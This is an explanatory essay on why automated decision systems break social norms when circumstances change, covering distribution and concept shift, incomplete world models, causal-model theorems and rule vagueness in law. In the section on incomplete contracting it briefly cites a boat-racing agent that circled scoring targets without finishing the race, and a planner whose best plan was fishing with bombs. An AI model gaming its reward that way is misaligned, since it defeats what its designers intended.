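# When Automated Decision Systems Meet Changed Circumstances and Break Social Norms

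## What is a context-shift failure, and when does it violate a social norm?

A context-shift failure occurs when an automated system works as designed in circumstances its builders did not account for, and people judge the result wrong. These failures occur in hospitals, benefit offices, online shops and on public roads. They affect both software that follows hand-written rules and software that learns from data.

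A small household accident shows most of the elements of a context-shift failure. In August 2016, a family in Little Rock, Arkansas, had their Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, set to clean the house at 1:30 every morning. One night their puppy fouled the living room, apparently for the first time, according to The Next Web's *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop* (2016). The Roomba's makers had designed it for dust and small debris, and the news site Splinter reported that it did not detect the mess. It drove through and continued its cycle over carpets, furniture legs and toy boxes. The owner, Jesse Newton, found trails 25 feet long and the machine in the middle of the floor with its green light on, "like everything's okay", he wrote in a post that BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way* reprinted. He spent three hours cleaning up.

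Judged by its schedule and route, the vacuum cleaner worked normally that night, but a human cleaner who did what it did would be fired. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use the incident, which they place in Florida, to illustrate a negative side effect. They use this term for an unwanted effect of an action that the system's model or objective does not take into account. They interpret the vacuum cleaner as performing its task, perhaps even optimally, given the information it had.

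The vacuum cleaner is a simple automated decision system. Such systems are software that makes or triggers decisions about people or actions in the world, whether by fixed rules or by learning from data. Official definitions are about as broad. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists rules-based systems alongside deep learning, and the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it.

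Every such system works from a model of its environment. The model includes everything the system represents about its situation, including its inputs, its assumptions and the expected effects of its actions. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) defines the environment as the real world that generates a system's data and is affected by the system's decisions. The environment always contains more than the model represents. A vacuum cleaner's model might include walls, furniture and ordinary dirt. The model in Newton's vacuum cleaner did not include dirt that spreads when a brush touches it, so the machine could not steer around it.

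### Distribution shift and context shift

Engineers usually describe a change of circumstances by the traces it leaves in data. Let x stand for the input a system receives (the pixels of a picture, say, or a blood-pressure reading) and y for the correct answer. Write P₁ for probabilities in the data the builders used and P₂ for probabilities in the data the system meets in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the two:

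P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y)

The probability that an input and an answer occur together is the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input, P(x) · P(y | x). The difference can therefore come from either factor.

In a covariate shift the inputs change in frequency, but the same input still calls for the same answer:

P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), while P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime pictures and then has to work at night. Dark images become common, but what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change.

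In a concept shift the same input now calls for a different answer:

P₁(y | x) ≠ P₂(y | x), while P₁(x) = P₂(x)

Suppose a medical body lowers the threshold for high blood pressure. The same patients come in with the same readings, but some now need a different label.

(The vocabulary is a mess. Some authors write "concept drift" for concept shift alone, while *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) applies it to any change over time in the process that generates the data.)

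*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) sets out these formulas and notes that most real shifts change the inputs, the answers and the relation between them all at once. More fundamentally, Groh argues that a distribution shift is only a symptom, because the formulas describe a difference between two sets of numbers but not its cause. Groh therefore introduced the term "context shift" for changes in the data-producing process that a person would find meaningful. The paper names three drivers: a sample that leaves out some people or things, deliberate tampering with inputs, and the passage of time, as when a collection of pictures of phones from before 2010 contains only flip phones.

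In a classic example from the paper, an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn the background instead of the animal, and call a cow on a beach a camel. Statistics can show that the new pictures differ from the old ones, but explaining the difference takes some knowledge of cows and beaches. Groh accepts that this makes context shift harder to characterize than distribution shift. Two datasets are enough to measure a distribution shift, while dealing fully with context shift would require knowing the whole population and how it varies over time and space.

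Groh's subject is prediction error, the gap between a good test score and poor results in production. Decisions need a somewhat wider term, because a prediction can stay correct while the right thing to do about it changes. A phone that rings for an incoming call is right about the call in the office and right about it again at a funeral. From here on, then, a context shift is a change in the circumstances behind the data that alters which decision is right or which rule applies. (Hodge and colleagues' "contextual shift" is a narrower idea. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge it planned to use has closed.)

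Under this definition, many distribution shifts are not context shifts. For example, a marketing campaign can change a shop's data overnight without making any decision rule worse. The practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found shifts easy to detect but had trouble distinguishing technical failures from harmless changes.

### What makes a rule a social norm

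A social norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour in a group, which members uphold by disapproving of violators or penalising them. These penalties, called sanctions, range from silence or exclusion to fines. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) finds that the social sciences roughly share this understanding, though the disciplines stress different parts of it.

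Laws, like social norms, come with disapproval and penalties. But Bicchieri describes a law as an explicit rule that the state lays down, specifying whom it binds, under what conditions and with what penalty. Social norms often go unspoken and nobody can say when they began, which is one reason programmers find them hard to write into software. Most workplaces have both a contract that a court could enforce and expectations that colleagues enforce by gossip and blacklisting.

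A social norm differs from a personal preference because it depends on a group. One tenant's dislike of hearing a vacuum cleaner at 1:30 in the morning is a preference. The building has a norm if everyone there would think badly of a person who vacuums at that hour, and everyone knows it. That norm applies even to a tenant who privately sees no harm in the noise.

A system that learns from records of behaviour can easily mistake a statistical regularity for a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning, which most people do regardless of what they expect of others. The same entry also describes a norm with no visible regularity. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that they would not have to share a kill. Hardly anyone shared, even though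 the duty to share was strong enough to shape their whole day. Software trained on a log of those hunts would learn that the Ik hunt alone, but not that they do so because of a duty to share.

On Bicchieri's account, people conform to a norm because they believe that enough others conform and that enough others think they should (and may punish them if they don't). If they lose either belief, their motive to conform weakens.

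Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe norms as a community's classification of conduct as "good" or "bad", which any representative member can be expected to apply in the same way. They borrow the idea of a classifier from machine learning, where a spam filter sorts mail into two bins. Their model shows why the labels have to be shared. A seller deals with two buyers and is tempted to cheat. Cheating is still profitable if one buyer stops buying for a round, but not if both do. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so they can act together only if they have a common way of labelling what the seller did. Hadfield and Weingast built the model to explain law, where an identifiable body announces the labels. Common labels seem just as necessary wherever punishment takes several people and no such body exists.

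Sanctions are good evidence of a norm but not a strict test for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some social norms carry no sanctions, and that people often comply even when nobody could catch them.

None of this theory was developed for machines, and shaming a machine accomplishes nothing. A workable test is to ask whether the group would disapprove of a person who did the same thing in the same circumstances. If it would, the system has violated a norm, and any sanction falls on whoever owns, runs or sells it. The test is rough, since people may well hold machines to different standards than they hold each other.

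### Three triggers

Sometimes the context shifts because the world changes over time. In 2008 researchers at Google found that searches about flu tracked the illness's spread, and built a model to predict outbreaks. It did well at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the exact causes remain unknown but points to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's changes to its own product. Norms can change too. Smoking in public without asking was once normal, and a system that had learned the manners of that period would now give offence.

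In other cases, the circumstances change because the system is used in a new place. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner misidentified the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and seized it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the road layout, weather and other vehicles differ from what its designers expected.

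The third trigger is a rule that was missing from the model all along. Saisubramanian and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose developers have tested it carefully for obeying traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians. It drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. This is the best available action for a system that minimises travel time and whose model omits the norm against splashing people. That norm is older than the car, so the context shift here is a change in the situation. The norm doesn't apply on a dry road, but it does when the car is near a puddle and a pedestrian.

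The triggers can coincide. The mess in Newton's living room was a new event in that house, and it also exposed a gap that had been in the machine since it was made. The distinction still matters in practice, because a change over time or a change of place often leaves some mark in the data that an engineer can look for, while a rule that no one ever represented may leave none.

### Accuracy and norms come apart

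A system is accurate when its output matches the facts it is supposed to report or predict. Whether it follows a social norm is a separate question, and both accurate and inaccurate systems sometimes follow norms and sometimes violate them.

| | Norm kept | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | A robot vacuum cleaner detects crumbs on an empty kitchen floor and removes them. | A shop's software correctly infers from lotion purchases that a customer is pregnant, and posts baby coupons to a home where she has told nobody. |
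| **Inaccurate** | Google's flu model predicts twice the true amount of flu. | A robot vacuum cleaner takes a sleeper's hair for dust and seizes it. |

The top right cell matters most in practice because the system passes the usual checks. The fault lies in acting on the inference about the pregnancy, even though the inference is correct. Retraining the model on more data would only make such inferences more accurate.

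How to classify the Little Rock vacuum cleaner's failure depends on how accuracy is measured. The machine was accurate if the measure is floor covered, but extremely inaccurate if it is floor cleaned. MITRE's *Five AI Fails* (2021) recommends judging an AI system's success by its impact on people ahead of its accuracy, false alarm rate or efficiency. That priority is sensible, but impact alone doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. A flu model that is wrong and a coupon system that is tactless both have a bad impact, yet they need different repairs.

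Avoiding machine learning does not help, because fixed rules fail in this way as readily as learned models do. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that any model of a complex real-world setting will be incomplete, "handcrafted or machine acquired", because no designer can list every relevant detail and no dataset contains them all. They argue from how people make models and give no failure rates, but the examples support them. A fixed rule has no training data to drift away from, but its author wrote it with certain cases in mind. The 1:30 start in Little Rock was a reasonable fixed rule for a house where the puppy had never had an accident in the living room. The Boston cars had instructions not to run into obstacles, which nobody would want to remove, and their developers got them moving again by adding the knowledge that a car can edge forward until the birds take fright.

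## Why does a system with a partial model fail when circumstances change?

In the early decades of AI, researchers tried to write down, as sentences of logic, what a program would need to know to act sensibly in ordinary life. Their models remained incomplete because they could not list all the conditions an action depends on or all of its effects.

### Conditions and effects that nobody can list

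The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating every condition that a rule depends on. The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated it with a rowboat in *Circumscription* (1980). A program that plans to cross a river needs a rule that boats carry people over water. For a rowboat, the rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. People can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy imagines someone objecting to the solution of a river-crossing puzzle because the boat might leak, and then because a sea monster might swallow it.

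McCarthy's remedy was to let the program assume that the boat works unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those it can derive from the facts it has. The conclusion that the boat works is provisional, since one new fact, such as a leak, can overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* cites as an advantage of such rules that a programmer can add exceptions later without rewriting them. But McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is right only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, so the program will send out a leaking boat if nobody has entered the leak.

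The ramification problem is the corresponding problem with an action's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person walking into a room. Their shirt enters the room too, and a program has to be told this or infer it. Its other example is a suitcase with two locks, which is open only when both locks are. Opening the left lock opens the suitcase only if the right one is already open. Someone who had only tried the left lock with the right one shut would conclude, on good evidence, that the left lock has no effect on the suitcase.

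Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, cites both problems as the reason nobody can build a complete model of the world. For example, a car engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because it would need an enormous amount of training data. By a rough rule from learning theory, a learned model's error rate grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so leaving things out is often good engineering.

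Today's language models can list far more things that stop a car from starting than any programmer of McCarthy's day could have typed. But neither a driver nor software can check for every one of them before each trip. Both have to assume that most of these problems are absent, which is safe only while exceptions stay rare.

### Side effects of an incomplete model

Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute negative side effects to the same cause. One of their examples is a car that splashes through puddles. It could predict the path of every drop and still have no reason to slow down, so a better physics model would not fix the problem. They also describe a robot that can detect the scratch it just made on a wall but has no information that scratches are unwelcome.

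Even a competent developer can leave side effects out of a system's model, because side effects are hard to think of in advance. Many also depend on what users object to, which varies between people and cultures and is difficult to encode.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals is at the dangerous end. |
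| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken. |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car can't avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them. |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs by pushing boxes over them does so often in a house full of rugs. |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips while pushing a box may scratch the wall in only 20% of slips. |
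| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch. |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | A car that soaks pedestrians still reaches its destination. |

A side effect's frequency is the property most closely tied to changed circumstances. A side effect can be rare over all uses of a product but common in a small subset of them. A car tested in a dry city might never splash anybody there, then splash people daily after moving to a rainy one.

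Whether anyone notices a side effect depends largely on its exclusivity, meaning whether it stops the system from finishing its task. A side effect that does is relatively easy to identify because the task fails. A car that splashes someone still finishes its trip, so its records would show an ordinary trip that ended on time.

The taxonomy sorts problems and isn't based on a count of incidents. It includes only a conjecture that many side effects fall in the middle range of severity, where the harm deserves attention but not a recall. It places the splashing car in this range. None of the seven properties records whether a group would disapprove of the effect. A puddle splash and a garden sprinkler splash could have the same entry for every property, though people would forgive the sprinkler splash sooner.

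### How a cheap omission becomes expensive

A change in circumstances can turn a sensible omission from a model into a bad one. A hypothetical pricing system, for example, has data on demand but not on whether there is an emergency. When demand is high, it can raise the price or leave it alone. Raising the price gains 10 in ordinary times and loses 1,000 in an emergency, while leaving it alone scores 0 in both cases.

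Let p be the share of high-demand periods that are emergencies. Always raising the price then earns, on average,

10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

If 0.1% of high-demand periods are emergencies, this comes to 8.99, and raising the price is clearly the better policy. If half of them are, it comes to −495. The two policies tie at p = 10/1,010, or about 1%.

| Share of emergencies | Always raise | Never raise | Raise except in emergencies |
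|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 0 | 9.99 |
| 1% | −0.10 | 0 | 9.90 |
| 10% | −91 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | −495 | 0 | 5 |

The last column is for a system that has data on emergencies. Suppose the builders trained their system without that data when emergencies made up 0.1% of high-demand periods. The data would have added 9.99 − 8.99 = 1.00 per decision. If collecting it cost more than that, the builders were right to do without it, given the conditions they knew.

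The incentive may be even weaker in practice, because training data are a sample. A record of 1,000 high-demand periods has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of containing no emergencies. In such a record, always raising the price gets the maximum score of 10, so data on emergencies can't improve the result.

Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy in the same situation. If p is the share of emergencies, always raising the price has a regret of 1,000p relative to the policy in the last column. That regret rises from 1 to 500 as p rises from 0.1% to 50%, with no change to the software.

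Most of that regret comes from keeping the old rule, and only a little from failing to tell emergencies from ordinary periods. A company that knew only that emergencies had become common could stop raising prices and score 0 instead of −495. Knowing which periods were emergencies would raise its score to 5.

The example also shows that the type of shift depends on what the model contains. The pricing system faces a concept shift, because the same input (high demand) now requires a different price. If high demand is no more common than before, the system's inputs look exactly as they did in training. A system with data on emergencies would instead face a covariate shift, because emergencies have become more frequent but the right price in an emergency has not changed.

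All this assumes that somebody wrote the loss of 1,000 into the objective. In real emergency pricing, much of the loss comes from public anger, which doesn't show up in the revenue from a sale. A system that maximises revenue alone would raise the price even with perfect data on emergencies, and could use the data to find the buyers with the fewest alternatives.

### The asthma shortcut

A system that learns from data can also leave out a cause because something else in the data stands in for it. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an early and well-documented example from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia.

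The project's goal was to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

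Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought that people with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

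The "low risk" prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, but using it to send someone home would have been dangerous because it would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. Using the system would itself have changed the circumstances. A standard accuracy test can't detect this problem, since the test patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care, and the shortcut is likely to raise the score on such a test.

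The project never used the neural networks on patients, so they harmed no one. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The project chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but in a single visible weight that a person could change.

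Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the project's patients. It adds together risk curves, one for each patient attribute, plus a few terms for pairs of attributes. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could repair it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its curve. The new model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. A readable model makes an odd pattern visible, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise it as odd and work out its cause.

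### What doing well under many shifts requires

In both examples, the system's model is missing a cause. The pricing system has no data on emergencies, and the pneumonia models had no record that intensive care was keeping asthma patients alive. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system must learn the causes to do well under many different shifts in circumstances.

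A causal model, as the term is used here, is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A hospital can use correlations alone to find how often asthma patients die, but with a causal model it can also predict what would happen to them if it stopped sending them to intensive care.

Richens and Everitt treat a distribution shift as an outside change to one or more variables. The change might set a variable to a fixed value, add a constant to it, or do either with some probability. In the pricing example, raising the share of high-demand periods that are emergencies from 0.1% to 50% amounts to forcing an emergency in about half of those periods and leaving the rest alone.

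They measure performance by regret, written δ and counted in average utility (the score that the system is supposed to maximise). They prove three theorems:

1. Suppose a system makes the best decision under every shift of this kind. Then, for almost all decision tasks, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility.
2. Suppose its regret is at most δ under every such shift. Then its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model. The errors in the probabilities vanish when δ is 0 and grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction.
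3. In the other direction, a causal model whose probabilities are all within a small error ε of the truth is enough to find policies with low regret, which grows in proportion to ε.

So an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret across these shifts.

The proof relies on flip points like the 1% in the pricing example. Suppose someone asks the pricing system what it would do if an outside force caused an emergency in a fraction q of high-demand periods, on top of the usual rate p. Emergencies would then make up q + (1 − q)p of those periods. The best policy switches from raising the price to leaving it alone when this total reaches 10/1,010. If the system switches at q = 0.89%, the usual rate must be 0.1%, so the rate can be worked out from the system's decisions alone. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of question for every variable that affects the utility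 to recover the whole diagram.

The second theorem implies that a system without a roughly correct causal model must do badly under at least one shift in the set. It doesn't identify the shift, and the shift may never happen. If emergencies never exceed 0.5% of high-demand periods, for example, a company could raise the price whenever demand is high and do reasonably well forever. The theorems therefore show that the builders of a partial model cannot promise good results under every change, not that every partial model will fail.

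### Assumptions and omissions

The most restrictive assumption is that the system's decisions affect only the score, not the environment. This fits pure prediction, such as labelling pictures, but it excludes the pneumonia case, because sending a patient home changes the care the patient receives. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expected the theorems to hold without it.

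They also assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. If one policy were best under every shift, a system could follow it without knowing anything about the environment.

The system is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the necessity result stronger, because adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge the system needs for a known change it also needs for an unknown one. They compare the system to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients and has to work out from existing knowledge how the treatment changes diseases and symptoms.

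The same argument doesn't show that a causal model is sufficient. A pricing system with a perfect causal model will keep raising prices if it receives no information that emergencies have become common.

The necessity theorems assume a given, fixed utility function, which is their biggest gap when it comes to social norms. When a group adopts a new norm, the physical consequences of an action may stay the same while their acceptability changes, and this changes the utility. The third theorem partly addresses this gap, because a good causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility defined over the model's variables. If someone states the new rule in terms of those variables, the system can work out how to follow it, but the theorem gives no way for the system to discover the rule.

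The analysis also doesn't cover selection bias, where the data contain only some kinds of cases, or shifts that introduce new variables. The puppy's accident in Little Rock looks like a new variable for the vacuum cleaner.

Even a builder who wants a causal model may be unable to get one from the available data. Data on how often two things occur together generally fit either direction of cause and effect, and collecting more of the same data doesn't settle which is right. Richens and Everitt note that further assumptions or data from interventions can settle it. In the pneumonia project, the explanation came from asking the doctors.

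### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops the assumption that decisions do not affect the environment. ("Mediation" means that a decision affects the score through the environment.) This extends the analysis to cases like the hospital's and to cars that alter the traffic around them. The method in an earlier short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires that the system make the best decision under every shift and that the investigator already know the utility function and which variables are directly connected to the decision. The short version left the study of systems that make good but not optimal decisions to later work.

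Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, changed the question from new circumstances to new goals. They consider an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, in an environment that it can observe fully and whose workings never change. Suppose it can achieve any goal made of up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its choices contain a prediction P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

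√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is looser for rare events than for common ones, relative to their probability. For an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5, and at most 0.0047 for an event with a probability of 0.001. The second limit is nearly five times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within the bound. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude more generally that a capable agent may never have to learn about some rare events. They also show that an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have learned any of these probabilities. The invented pricing system is close to that case because it makes one isolated decision at a time.

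Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent can plan perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs to know this once something interferes with one of them. Good performance on a wide range of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system will cope when circumstances change.

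The two papers by Richens and co-authors assume good performance in every case in their sets. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only good average performance, and allows for agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. The argument turns predictions into bets with two sides. If one side wins 90% of the time, an agent whose regret on that bet is 1% of the best achievable score can choose the wrong side at most 1.1% of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, the same agent could be wrong about a quarter of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore learn the distinctions that matter a lot in its tests, but can ignore the others. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states "that are never tested by the goals". A builder who never tests a system on emergencies therefore has no grounds for expecting it to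 recognise one.

The work closest to the pricing problem is *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). The agent in the paper isn't told which set of circumstances it is in and has only its own history to go on. Suppose it can reach a state that looks identical in two sets of circumstances, but no action there is right in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the agent performs nearly optimally in both, its memory when it reaches that state must differ between them. How close to optimal it must be for this to hold depends on how bad a wrong action is and how reliably a good policy passes through that state. If some action is acceptable in both sets of circumstances, the agent can take it without telling them apart.

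High demand is an ambiguous state of this kind. The right response is to raise the price when emergencies are at 0.1% but to leave it alone when they are at 50%. A pricing system that stores only the current level of demand has to respond the same way in both cases.

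## Why are social norms hard to build into a decision system?

Even a good causal model doesn't specify which social norms a system should follow, so somebody has to state them. Philosophers of law argued about how to state rules long before programmers faced the problem.

### Unclear edges

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

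A park keeper can wait until the first skater turns up to decide whether to allow roller skates, but software that controls the gate needs a rule in advance. If the park's managers haven't set one, the programmer will. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that programmers who fill such gaps in effect usurp the authority to make policy.

The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller argued in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that a rule's words alone don't settle even the cases that seem clear. He imagined a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. One is a passenger waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, who is sitting upright and snoring gently. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller thought a judge could fine the second man, free the first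 and still be faithful to the law, because its target is people who use the station as a bedroom. A system that applied the law using an accurate sleep sensor would fine the passenger and free the man with the blanket.

Some unclear cases are foreseeable. Anyone who writes a rule requiring headlights after dark knows that dusk will cause trouble, and a programmer can deal with it by choosing a light level. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes this ordinary vagueness from what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, the possibility that even a precise term becomes vague when something unforeseen happens. The standard example is J.L. Austin's goldfinch, which meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes, something a more precise definition would not have prepared anyone for.

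### Exceptions

A rule often gives the wrong result even when its wording is clear. Schauer retells a case from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation in the street despite a law against drawing blood there. The surgeon has certainly drawn blood, but the emergency reverses the verdict. Another fact could reverse it again, such as the patient being conscious and refusing the operation.

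Such rules are called defeasible because a new fact can defeat their conclusion. They resemble McCarthy's assumption that a boat works unless something prevents it. But a leak physically stops the boat from working, while the emergency changes only how people judge the bleeding.

Hart argued that nobody can list a legal rule's exceptions in advance. Even twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways, and the verdict could in principle change between any two of them. In practice exceptions follow patterns, so nobody needs a million separate rules. But a pattern learned from common combinations may fail for one that has never occurred.

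Software can also lack a place to record the decisive fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field was for recording foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally true, but anyone who knew the reason would have seen that it wrongly suggested less need for care.

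### What nobody writes down

Surgeons and sleeping passengers were exceptions to written rules, but many norms are not written down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades.

In their example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Though the agreement looks complete, neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Writing a complete contract is routinely impossible because it would have to specify what each party does and receives in every possible state of the world.

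Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function (the formula that scores an AI system's actions) as a contract with the system, and find that it is incomplete for much the same reasons:

- The designers don't think of a circumstance.
- They could cover it, but the effort costs more than it seems worth. The builders who left emergencies out of the pricing system were in this position.
- They know what they want but have no workable way to express it. In contracts, the obstacle is a condition that a court can't verify. In AI, it is a learning problem that nobody has solved.
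- They deliberately leave a gap and plan to revise the terms when they know more.

They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The analogy between a hired worker and an AI system is imperfect because the worker has interests of their own, while the system has only the objective its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that the system's objective still conflicts with the designer's interests whenever the stated objective differs from the intended one. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race.

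Incomplete contracts between people mostly work because culture and law supply the missing terms. A pea farmer doesn't need a hurricane clause if the buyer, the neighbours and any court would read one into the agreement. A conventional optimiser works only from what is written down. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) describes a hypothetical planning program whose reward rises with the quantity of fish caught and falls with the effort. Its best plan is to fish with bombs. Someone can add a constraint against bombs, but people take so many other conditions for granted, often unconsciously, that they can't list them all.

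Language models have narrowed this gap because their training text includes a great deal about farming, trade and hurricanes. A current model could probably supply the missing clause about the peas. It would supply local, recent or arbitrary norms less reliably, because its training text may not contain them.

### Arbitrary norms and silent sanctions

Dress codes and greeting rituals have little or no direct effect on anyone's welfare, yet groups enforce them vigorously. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, call such norms "silly rules" and, drawing on earlier research, consider them essential to keeping a group's whole system of norms stable. Almost any rule can survive if enough people punish those who break it.

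Some social norms are arbitrary, so a system can't work them out by reasoning from a purpose, as a judge can when deciding whether a railway station's ban on sleeping applies to a tired passenger. The purpose of a funeral, for example, doesn't determine whether mourners should wear black or white. Both colours are customary somewhere, and wearing the wrong one gives offence. A system has to be told the rule or learn it by watching what people do.

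Learning norms by watching people is slow, because sanctions rarely show which rule somebody broke. Wynn and colleagues, in whose experiments language models learned invented norms with mixed success, list silence, avoidance, withdrawn cooperation and exclusion among the usual signals. Online communities often remove a post without explanation. If a newcomer posts in a workplace channel and nobody answers, the message may have been too long, too familiar or badly timed, or perhaps nobody had anything to add.

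A newcomer who sees only whether a message gets a reply learns at most one yes-or-no answer from each message. Identifying one rule among 1,000 equally likely candidates would therefore take about ten messages even if the newcomer designed each one as a perfect test and nobody stayed silent for an unrelated reason, and a real group might stop reading before then.

A shop's software may get even less feedback when it breaks a norm. Customers punish the shop by leaving, and a customer who left over a tactless coupon looks the same in the sales data as one who moved house.

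### Differences between groups and over time

The same written rule can carry different norms. Schauer recalls that American baseball's two major leagues once differed over what counted as a strike, although their umpires applied the same rule book. An umpire who used the other league's standard would have faced criticism. Software given only the rule book couldn't have called strikes properly in both leagues.

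The same fact can also be acceptable in one kind of decision and improper in another. Sileno and colleagues point out that many people would reject a court's use of ethnicity as evidence against a defendant, while very few would object to a recommender that used factors related to ethnicity to suggest the colour of a dress. (That second judgement is their own guess. They cite no survey.)

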